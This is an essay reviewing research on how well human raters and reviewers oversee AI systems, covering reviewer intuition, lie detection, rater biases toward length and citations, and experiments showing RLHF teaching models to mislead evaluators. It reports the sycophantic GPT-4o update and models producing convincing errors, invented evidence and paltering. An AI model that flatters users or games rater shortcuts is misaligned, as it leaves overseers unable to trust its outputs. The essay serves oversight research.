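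The same advice could suit people who watch AI agents, but when problems are rare, more of the alarms are false. Each radiologist's top 20 contained about 28% of the cancers and 5% of the normal images. Suppose a reviewer flagged bad and normal actions at these rates among 1,000 agent actions, 20 of them bad. The reviewer would catch 5 or 6 bad actions and raise 49 false alarms. About one alarm in ten would be right, which may be enough to justify a closer look but not to block an action.

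If feedback builds this skill, radiologists who get more feedback should do better. Gandomkar and colleagues found some sign of this. Readers who had performed more biopsies in the past year, or who read more screening cases each week, were somewhat better at spotting cancers at a glance, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.33. Years of experience reading mammograms made no difference. These results fit Kahneman and Klein's account, but the researchers tested 13 such characteristics against three measures of performance, and about two of those 39 tests would come out significant by chance.

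### Lies offer weaker cues

Overseers would most like a reliable hunch about deception, but the evidence from human liars is discouraging. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical* (Levine, 2019) reports that across nearly 300 tests, people told truths from lies with about 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For a judge with no bias toward either answer, 54% corresponds to a d′ of 0.2, about as well as the radiologists did on images with no visible sign of cancer.

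Experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. *Can lies be detected unconsciously?* (Moi and Shanks, 2015) reports from a review of 108 studies that police officers, detectives and judges are no better at it than other people. One likely reason is that an officer who believes a good liar seldom finds out about the mistake.

Some psychologists suspected that conscious thought was the problem. In their theory, it can handle only a few cues and weights them wrongly, while unconscious thought can combine many weak ones. In 2013 Reinhard, Greifeneder and Scharmach reported five experiments that supported this theory. In the first, people watched videos of speakers describing a real or an invented internship. Those who then spent three minutes on a word puzzle detected lies better than those who spent the time thinking about the videos.

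Moi and Shanks tried to repeat this with 226 people in two experiments. Participants watched eight people describe a real or invented holiday, and only then learned that some had been lying. One group judged immediately, another did a word puzzle for three minutes first, and a third thought about the videos for three minutes first.

| Average d′ | Judged at once | After a puzzle | After thinking |
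|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (116 people) | −0.10 | −0.13 | −0.26 |
| Experiment 2 (110 people) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The groups did not differ significantly in either experiment, and the data were about five times as likely if distraction has no benefit as if it has one. In the first experiment, people did worse than chance overall, apparently because the speakers were so convincing. For the second, the researchers told new speakers that when they lied, they should show cues that the 2013 study had found people using, such as fidgeting less and pausing more. Sensitivity rose whether or not people had thought about the videos.

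This result counts against unconscious thought, but it gives little support to careful thought either. The people who deliberated had the lowest scores in both experiments, though not by a significant margin. They also had to recall eight similar videos and couldn't watch them again or check any of the stories. An overseer who rereads an AI system's log is in a better position.

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, argues that this difference in position is what matters. Nervousness, pauses and gestures vary so much from person to person that they give hardly any sign of lying, whether the listener processes them consciously or not. He thinks people should check facts and consider motives instead, and notes that more than two dozen experiments since 2006 have achieved much better accuracy with approaches other than watching how a speaker behaves. He also argues that people believe what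 they hear unless something makes them suspicious, so an inattentive listener will tend to accept a lie.

The dispute has not quite ended. Levine concedes that the 2013 experiments look convincing on their own, and he counted five results for the unconscious advantage and four failures to find it. Differences in method could also matter. Moi and Shanks used videos less than half as long as those in the original first experiment, and people watched them at home instead of in a laboratory. Levine expects researchers to abandon the idea eventually, but calls this his opinion.

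Even if the hypothesis were true, it would be of limited use to an overseer, because it concerns cues such as posture and facial expression, which a chatbot's text does not have. Levine's advice is easier to apply. A person who suspects that an agent has lied about running a test can look for the test's output.

### The testers who felt something was off

When OpenAI was preparing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, its formal tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and so did its A/B test with a small share of users. But some of the expert testers who had spent time talking with the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

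OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) for some time, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly reported it. Some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The company also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It decided to launch the update.

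By the Sunday after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, then withdrew the update. The company later wrote that the launch had been the wrong call and that the testers' impressions had been "hinting at something important".

Both the users and the testers judged intuitively, so this case is not simply a victory for intuition. The users in the A/B test reacted to single answers or short conversations, and their approval misled the company. The testers couldn't give reasons for their judgment, but they didn't make it quickly, and they were experienced model designers who know OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour well. Their hunch was more like the neonatal nurses' than like that of a user who glances at an answer and clicks thumbs up or down.

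A single case also can't give a false-alarm rate. The testers may feel that something is off about almost every new model, in which case the feeling carries little information. People are also likely to remember this hunch because the launch went badly. To use invented figures, suppose that one update in ten is bad and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones. If they also feel uneasy about 40% of the good ones, an update that makes them uneasy has an 18% chance of being bad. If they feel uneasy about only 5% of the good ones, the chance is 64%. A company could estimate the real figures by recording its testers' impressions before every launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

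OpenAI responded by saying it would let such impressions block a launch even when the numbers look good, and it began to add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. The new tests may be the more dependable improvement, because they turn a vague feeling into something people can measure on the next model. But they will only detect sycophancy, so the company will still depend on somebody noticing that the model feels odd to catch the next unfamiliar fault.

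### Why people discount hunches

OpenAI's decision may reflect a general preference for deliberation over intuition. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, gave participants short descriptions of a person who solves complex reasoning problems. The person either followed their intuition and spent little time or effort, or reflected deeply and took a long time. The descriptions also gave the person's past accuracy as very high or very low, or left it out. Participants rated how smart the person was and how good at reasoning, and said whether they would follow the person's advice.

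Participants preferred the deliberate thinker at every level of accuracy. The preference was strongest when they had no information about accuracy, which makes sense if people assume that careful thinkers are usually right. But it remained when the researchers said both thinkers had scored 95%, and when they reworded the description so that the intuitive thinker did not *need* much time. It appeared in English-speaking countries, France and India. Raoelison and De Neys reported the same preference in another 241 people in *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers* (May 2026).

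In one of the studies, participants could win a pound by betting on someone to solve a problem. About 77% bet on the accurate deliberate thinker and 22% on the accurate intuitive one. Participants were told only that both had "very high" accuracy, so some may have assumed that the deliberate thinker was slightly more accurate. The version with identical 95% scores rules out this explanation for the ratings but not for the bets.

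The preference for deliberation is itself largely intuitive. People showed it when they had about six seconds to read the description and respond, and also when they had to remember a pattern of crosses while responding. ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 gave very similar ratings, probably because their training texts express the same belief. If newer models show the same preference, AI systems used to grade other systems' work might favour answers that look laborious.

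These experiments measured whom people trust, so they can't show who deserves that trust. De Neys told Dolan (2025), in an interview for *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter*, that believing good thinking should look effortful "may make us undervalue genuinely skilled intuition in experts".

The preference also depends on the subject. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, found that people favour intuition when a choice should express who they are. *Intuitive judgments of strangers are more popular but not more accurate* compared 21,739 judgments by users of a quiz app, who had watched short videos of strangers and guessed what they were like. It found that people also prefer intuition for judging strangers, although their intuitive judgments are not more accurate. So people overrate intuition in some areas and probably underrate it in others, and how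 much they like a way of thinking is a poor guide to how well it works.

People often can't explain their hunches, which may be a better reason to discount them. *System 2 and Cognitive transparency* (2024) compared the reasons people gave for correct answers to reasoning problems. In two of three tasks, they gave sound reasons more often after deliberating than after answering intuitively. A manager who hears only that a model "felt" off can't check the claim or tell the engineers what to fix. The testers might have persuaded OpenAI if they had spent another hour collecting the answers that bothered them. But the company may have trusted numbers from many users over impressions from a few employees, and the experiments on deliberate thinkers did not test that kind of choice.

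### Which overseers get feedback

People who rate answers for training get a lot of practice but often little useful feedback. A rater who prefers one of two medical answers usually never learns whether a patient followed the advice or whether it helped. If the company checks raters against one another, they learn what other raters like, which could make their intuitions more uniform without making them more accurate. In the shopping experiment, learning how a purchase had turned out lowered customers' ratings of one chatbot.

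People who approve an agent's actions get feedback, but much of it is misleading. The quick reviewer in the invented example refused 57 of 1,000 actions and approved 943, including 12 bad ones. If 3 of those 12 cause a visible failure and the other 9 do damage that nobody notices, the reviewer sees 940 of the 943 approvals turn out fine, an apparent error rate of 0.3% when the real one is 1.3%. And if nobody investigates the refused actions, the reviewer never learns that 49 of the 57 refusals were unnecessary, except perhaps through annoyance at the delay. This experience would teach the reviewer to worry less and to recognise the visible failures, which need a human overseer least.

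Testers who try out a whole model before release are better placed, because millions of users soon show them what they missed. But they see few launches. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and its report a year later, while a radiologist may read 200 mammograms in a week. Testers read thousands of answers and can learn a lot from them about how models talk, but they can learn far less about when a feeling that something is off predicts a failed launch. Each new training method can also change the cues, so an intuition formed on last year's models may no longer apply.

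People who judge answers they can't check are the worst placed to develop reliable first impressions, because they often never learn the correct answer. They could practise on questions with known answers, but the example of the auditors suggests that this skill may not carry over to questions they can't check.

Companies can supply some of the missing feedback by planting bad actions among the AI's real ones and telling reviewers immediately after each decision whether they were right. The short training that improved people's first answers to reasoning problems gives some reason to expect this to work. But a company can only plant the kinds of misbehaviour it has thought of, and the GPT-4o testers were useful because they reacted to one the company was not testing for.

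## What raters respond to when they have a few minutes per answer

People who rate answers for training often have only a few minutes per answer, and the reward model learns from whatever they base their ratings on in that time.

### From the prompt to the click

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes the instructions given to 51 practising lawyers who rated AI-written legal work. The lawyer logs in to a website and reads a prompt, such as a request to find the provisions of a services agreement that would take effect if the company changed hands. The lawyer can download the agreement, then has to pick the better of two AI-written answers, even if they seem equally good. Under the instructions, lawyers should take no more than 20 minutes and may skim long documents or search them by keyword. Comments are optional, and the next pair appears once the lawyer has chosen.

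The median comparison took 1.92 minutes. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, that is enough for some 460 words. In half of the pairs, the two answers differed in length by roughly 600 words or more, so many lawyers must have skimmed. (Each lawyer saw the same three answers in three pairings, which saved some rereading.)

A bare click doesn't show whether the lawyer found a legal error, liked the headings or guessed. Developers who train on such choices commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score r and sets the chance that a rater prefers A to B at:

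P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward model learns scores that fit the clicks, and a coin toss counts as much as a firm conviction.

### Features that stand in for quality

Raters can see at a glance how long an answer is, how neatly it is laid out, how sure it sounds and how many references it has, but checking whether it is correct takes longer.

On the website Search Arena, people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous AI systems that search the web, and vote. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed about 12,000 votes and found that users preferred longer answers, with a coefficient of 0.334. By the Bradley-Terry formula, if two answers are otherwise evenly matched, one that is one unit longer on the study's normalised scale wins 58% of the time. The coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions.

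Users also preferred answers with more references. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting references had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so users apparently rewarded relevant and irrelevant references almost equally. These are correlations, and answers with many references may also have been better in other ways.

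Researchers who had access to the sources behaved differently from Search Arena's raters. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between AI answers to scientific questions. Having one standard deviation more references than the other answer lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 points. Length made no significant difference. The researchers' expertise may explain the contrast with Search Arena, but the analysis also adjusted for how much content each answer had that the other lacked. That adjustment may have reduced the measured effect of length, since extra content is one good reason to prefer a long answer.

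Votes on ordinary answers can't fully separate these features, because a long answer usually also has more lists and more facts. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. For every feature except vagueness, the judges were online workers who were paid a dollar for a three- or four-minute task and had to explain their choice in writing.

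On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features, though lists were an exception. The correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12. So a few minutes can be enough for raters to resist padding and jargon, at least when they must give reasons and the feature stands out. In a sample of widely used training data, where the features come mixed together, people chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Reward models trained on that data favoured the exaggerated features much more than people did, with a correlation of +0.36, so training may amplify a small preference among raters.

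People also accept answers more readily when the answers sound sure. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept what an AI partner told them. When the researchers added hedges to only the turns where the AI was wrong, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. That required knowing which turns were wrong. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty instead, 13 of 42 were on correct turns. Acceptance then fell by 16 percentage points on the flagged errors and by 18 on correct turns, though neither drop was statistically significant. If those drops are real, hedges placed this way made people more suspicious without making them better at distinguishing correct turns from wrong ones.

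The evidence on fluency is weaker. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three evaluators from their own research team judge chatbots' answers over three rounds. They report that the evaluators relied more on polish and structure as the tasks became denser. One chatbot described an AI summit that the researchers had invented, and cited credible sources on related topics. A rater who doesn't look up the summit itself is unlikely to discover that it was invented.

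### Comparing answers and scoring them

An obvious remedy for superficial rating is to have people work through a checklist. Yang and colleagues compared rating with and without a checklist on 30 tasks from commercial law. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote 50 answers at each of three quality levels. The researchers asked it for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance. They could then check whether raters ranked the answers in the intended order.

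On some tasks, a lawyer compared three answers in pairs. On others, the lawyer scored each of the three answers separately with a rubric, an expert-written list of 2 to 26 criteria that add or subtract points. The lawyers made 1,530 comparisons and gave 1,539 rubric scores.

| | Comparing two answers | Scoring one answer by rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| How often the better answer won | 66.9% | 54.2% |
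| Sensitivity, d′ (calculated from the win rate) | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |

Under the rubric, the answer with more points wins, and a tie counts as half a win. The win rate is the same kind of quantity as the AUC in the mammogram studies, so it converts to d′ the same way.

The comparisons look mediocre in the second row and excellent in the last because the last row pools many people's judgments. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of quality levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of the 17 will be right about 93% of the time. Pooling can't fix a rubric that fails to reward the better answers, because adding lawyers would only give a more precise measurement of the wrong total.

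The lawyers were answering different questions in the two tasks, so the results don't show that quick judgment beat careful judgment. In a comparison, they had to notice a difference between two texts and could weigh anything they thought important. With a rubric, they had to decide whether a single text met criteria that somebody else had written. The better and the worse answer received the same points on about three quarters of the criterion-by-criterion checks.

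AI graders help separate the effect of the question's form from the effect of human haste. Yang and colleagues tried eight models, and all of them recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the better answer in 89.0% of comparisons but gave it the higher rubric score only 46.5% of the time. This suggests that the form of the question, or these particular rubrics, caused much of the gap.

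Within each method, more time was associated with somewhat better results. The better answer won 70.8% of the comparisons in the slower half of the data and 64.9% in the faster half. For rubrics, the figures were 54.4% and 53.7%. But the lawyers chose their own pace, so the slower ones may simply have been more diligent.

Length complicates these results, because the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. The lawyers didn't just pick the longer answer, or they would have been right almost every time. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the excellent answer but replaced the worse one with a new version, which was longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

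A simple model splits the lawyers' advantage over guessing into a part L that comes with length and a part Q that comes from everything else:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length is associated with about two thirds of the advantage. If the answers were equally long, the lawyers would pick the excellent one 57% of the time, a d′ of about 0.25. This estimate is very uncertain, because the share of the advantage not associated with length could be anywhere from 5.8% to 56.5%. Some of L may be legitimate, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions, and the new long versions may have been better as well as longer.

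### The missing experiment on time

To find out what extra minutes do, researchers would have to randomly assign raters different amounts of time while keeping the AI answers and the question the same. No published experiment appears to have done this. One dataset records judgments made under several time limits, but they were about estimation problems and politicians' statements rather than AI outputs.

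*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with sufficient time judged the relevance, trustworthiness and stance of sources better than people who were short of time. The task was similar to rating a chatbot's answers, but participants evaluated source material instead. Extra time helped less with judging trustworthiness if a chatbot was available throughout. Among people with sufficient time, those with constant access scored 34.0%, and those without a chatbot scored 44.3%.

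Other studies record how long raters take without controlling it. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each judged 60 pairs of stories. The fastest rater took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418. Leaving out the fastest rater changed the results about as much as leaving out one of several slower raters, so speed alone did not indicate a bad rater.

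Most datasets don't allow this check. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that standard preference datasets don't log response times, although doing so would be easy. Its method uses the drift-diffusion model to estimate a population's average preference from choices and response times, since a fast choice usually indicates a stronger preference than a slow one.

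### Ratings without a settled preference

PRISM is a dataset of people's scores for AI answers. One person rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user wrote "Hello" and the AI returned the greeting and offered to help.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings like these record no preference. They draw on opinion survey research in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have had no opinion and made one up to be cooperative. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and the political scientist Philip Converse described them in 1964.

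Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. One rater was shown an AI's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87 points one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Other inconsistencies come from measurement, as when a rater misreads the task. A preference counts as settled only if it stays the same when the rater is retested and the question is reworded.

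They found 683 pairs of near-identical items in which one person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points, and 44 of those 136 involved exactly the same prompt, answer and model. They classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because they differed by 15 points or more, so the cases show that large reversals happen but not how often. The classification is also partly circular. They report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but generic content was one of their reasons for classifying an inconsistency that way. A person who scored the greeting 10 and then 100 might also have used the scale differently each time, and could still choose consistently between two greetings. Ghafouri and colleagues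 accept that comparing concrete answers is often easier than judging abstract values.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 points and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. Across three pairs of equivalent requests, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

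These errors matter more because they don't seem to cancel out. The less consistent raters also gave lower harm scores, by 13 points on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the totals towards leniency. But part of the link between inconsistency and low scores could be arithmetic, because a rater who gives nearly everything 100 will look consistent without necessarily judging well.

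They also consider the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with wording and content. But a person can pass an occasional check and still give little thought to a greeting.

### How to tell noise from a real view

Retesting is the most direct check of a rater's consistency. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled passages from research papers, partly by whether they found the wording annoying, and saw 80 items a second time without being told. The first annotator kept the same label on 61 of them and the second on 67. But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days. This looks like a shift in the annotator's threshold for calling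 a passage annoying (the "criterion" in signal detection theory), and a retest within a single day could have missed it.

Randomising the order reduces another kind of error, which comes from raters favouring one side. Suppose a rater has no preference between two companies' answers but clicks on the left one 70% of the time. If the same company's answer always appears on the left, it will seem to win 70% of the contests. With random placement it wins 50%, which is correct, but the rater's clicks still don't show which answer is better. Showing some pairs twice with the sides swapped would reveal which raters are choosing by position.

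Asking again after reflection can show whether more thought would change a rater's answer, but some answers change anyway. The first annotator changed 19 of 80 labels (24%) with no instruction to reconsider. If 24% of ratings changed after reflection, equally in both directions, reflection might have had no effect. A real effect should change more ratings than a simple retest does, or change them mainly in one direction, as when people who judged news headlines became less likely to believe the false ones. Since a first answer can influence the second, the test also needs a group that answers only after reflecting.

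None of these checks can detect an error that a rater makes every time, such as preferring the longer answer.

### Mood and fatigue

Ratings may also drift because the rater is tired or upset. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and validation. If this affects a fraction f of the ratings and raises the chance of choosing the sympathetic answer by δ in each, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With invented values of 20% and 15 percentage points, the shift is 3 points, and collecting more ratings does not reduce it.

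Shared working conditions would also make raters less independent. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their answers within a group correlate at 0.1, a standard formula says they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters:

1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1) ≈ 48

All of this is still a hypothesis. Most evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has measured the correlation among such raters or shown that strain changes their choices. Public datasets usually lack direct data on mood, workload, breaks or what a rater saw earlier in the day, so testing whether the taste for validation grows with exposure would require companies' private records.

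Fatigue is not much better documented. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) tried to account for fatigue when assigning work, but found no figures in its sources for how it affects performance on specific tasks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts. As they worked, the average length of their runs of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the late batches. The longer runs could mean that they were paying less attention, or that the mix of texts had changed. With three labels in random order, the average run is 1.5 if all are equally common and 1.8 if one of them makes up 60% of the total.

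### What should count as right without an answer key?

As with the moral dilemmas, a stable answer may still be wrong, and raters may agree with one another only because they all like long answers. Outcomes are useful for the shopping chatbot, but Yang and colleagues point out that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are bad. They built a quality difference into the answers instead, but lawyers with 20 or more years of experience picked the intended better answer in only 55.7% of comparisons, against 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The senior lawyers may be worse at this task, or they may disagree with how the researchers' prompt defined excellent legal work.

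The remaining option is the view a person holds after reflection. The best argument for it is that misaligned behaviour means conduct people would reject if they understood it, and reflection often improves understanding. A rater who rereads an answer and notices that it contradicts itself has learned something they missed at first.

Reflection can also change the standard by which people judge. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Flanagan and colleagues on whether someone had broken a rule. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering relied more on the rule's wording than people who had to answer within 4 seconds. Suppose a chatbot must never state medication doses, but it reads out the dose printed on a user's prescription. A quick rater might see no violation because the rule exists to prevent harm, while a slower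 one might see a violation because the wording forbids it. Neither has made an error in reasoning, so we can't tell who is right from how long they took.

A considered view therefore deserves more weight when the rater can say what they found on reflection, such as a source that didn't support a claim, because other people can check that reason. If a rater only feels differently after thinking for longer, there is little reason to replace the first answer with the second, and a developer would learn more by recording both. The most accurate record for the greeting that scored 10, 50 and 100 might be "no preference", an option the lawyers' website did not offer.

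## What happens when models are trained on quick approval

If raters prefer longer answers, a model trained on their ratings will learn to write longer ones. Padding is mostly a nuisance, but the same training can teach a model to make errors that raters overlook.

### How training selects convincing errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities. The true reward is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. The human rating is what a person with limited time thinks of the output. The proxy, the only one used in training, is an automatic score that stands in for the human rating and is usually a reward model's prediction of it.

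When the proxy score goes up, the true reward may go up too. But the model may also have found outputs that fool only the automatic score, such as a barely readable summary that scores well. People notice these outputs as soon as they look at them. Outputs that exploit a weakness the raters share are more dangerous, because the people who check the trained model will probably miss the same errors.

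As training makes high-scoring answers more likely, nobody checks whether they are right. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training tries to maximise:

average score − β × drift

A small β lets the scores push the model further. If training fully succeeds, the share of each kind of answer changes as follows, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

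Suppose half of a model's answers are right, 40% are clumsily wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Raters approve 80% of the right answers, 20% of the clumsy errors and 90% of the convincing ones. The reward model predicts these rates perfectly and uses them as scores.

| Invented figures | Before training | Moderate push (β = 0.2) | Hard push (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 73% | 40% |
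| Clumsy errors | 40% | 3% | 0% |
| Convincing errors | 10% | 24% | 60% |
| Answers that raters approve | 57% | 81% | 86% |
| Hit rate (errors that raters catch) | 66% | 18% | 10% |

Moderate training on quick approval makes the model more accurate, because most of the answers that raters reject are wrong. But most of the remaining errors are convincing. Errors that raters approve rise from 17% of all answers before training to 22% afterwards. With heavier training, accuracy falls below its starting level while approval keeps rising.

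If more careful raters approved only 40% of the convincing errors, the moderate push would raise accuracy to 94%, and the hard push would bring it close to 100%. So the most important thing to know about a group of raters is whether they approve convincing errors more often than right answers. Their overall accuracy may not show this, since convincing errors can be rare before training begins.

### Three minutes per question, ten minutes per program

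Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's errors harder for real people to catch. In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at a typical reading speed they had time to read only about a fifth of it. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct judgments.

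Wen and colleagues used two reward models for reading. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. There was no large collection of human judgments for programs, so the researchers imitated the evaluators. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests available. This rule correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (0.63) and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

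| Before RLHF → after RLHF | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programs, two simple tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Hit rate on wrong outputs | 59.0% → 34.9% | 53.3% → 29.8% | 70.4% → 52.1% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

Training hardly improved the models' accuracy. For programs, approval and evaluators' errors rose by almost the same amount, as one would expect if the net increase in approvals had all gone to wrong programs. For the reward model based on judgments of arguments, errors rose more than twice as much as approval, so evaluators must have rejected more right answers as well as accepted more wrong ones. Their error rate was 58.5%, worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

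Evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions in both cases. On programs, they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Training changed the models' wrong answers in ways that defeated the evaluators' usual checks. On reading questions, the original model's arguments for wrong answers were often contradictory or cited irrelevant evidence, while the trained model's were consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence. On programming tasks, the trained model's code had fewer separate parts with clear purposes, so evaluators found it harder to understand and relied more on tests. It also contained fewer of the obvious errors that evaluators look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator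 wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but programs like it often failed the evaluator's first test.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, giving credit only for correct answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer additional errors than they did after training on the proxy. This suggests the flawed reward caused much of the problem, and that reinforcement learning doesn't by itself make errors deceptive.

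Wen and colleagues never varied the time limits, so their experiment can't show how much extra time would have helped the evaluators. The first reading reward model led to the largest rise in errors, even though the people who judged the arguments used to train it had no time limit. A later examination of the experiment suggests a reason for this that has little to do with time.

### A reward model that never saw the story

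In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models for the reading task received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a reward model can assess whether an argument sounds good but can hardly assess whether it is true.

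The model under training also lacked most of the passage, because the code cut it off after a few hundred words. Chandna and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-4o, check the shortened passages, and it found that 86–88% did not contain enough information to settle the questions. When the researchers re-ran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing.

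They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but removed the passages, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the text accounted for much of the gain. Even without the passages, though, accuracy no longer fell as the proxy score rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the particular language model or way of answering.

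Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say that many developers have to shorten texts during training, and that withholding the passage imitates raters who don't have time to check a long source. Such time pressure is reasonable to study, but their design is an extreme version of it, because the reward model couldn't look up any quotations and a person with three minutes can look up a few.

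The dispute also affects what we can conclude from the unhurried ratings. According to Wen's first author, the raters did not have the whole story either, though Chandna and colleagues reply that they had other aids. The raters took their time but were not fully informed, and the reward model then learned from their judgments without seeing the text at all. We can therefore learn very little from the experiment about careful ratings by people who have read the source, used to train a reward model that can read it too.

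The critique is limited because Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. We don't know whether people would find the remaining 28% of wrong answers easier or harder to catch than the original model's errors. As in the invented example, a more accurate model can still make more convincing mistakes. The critique also weakens the programming result less than the reading results. The code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and related faults explained most of the effect.

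### Other evidence that approval and truth can separate

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback, as the flattering GPT-4o update illustrates. They question how strong this effect is when developers train on ratings from hired annotators, who may have clearer instructions and less personal interest in the answer.

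*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found the same gap between approval and truthfulness in a shopping test. After RLHF, an evaluator gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers, an increase of 48% over the original model. The model also used four kinds of misleading language more often: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements. Paltering is especially hard to catch for a rater who checks facts one at a time, because every fact may be correct.

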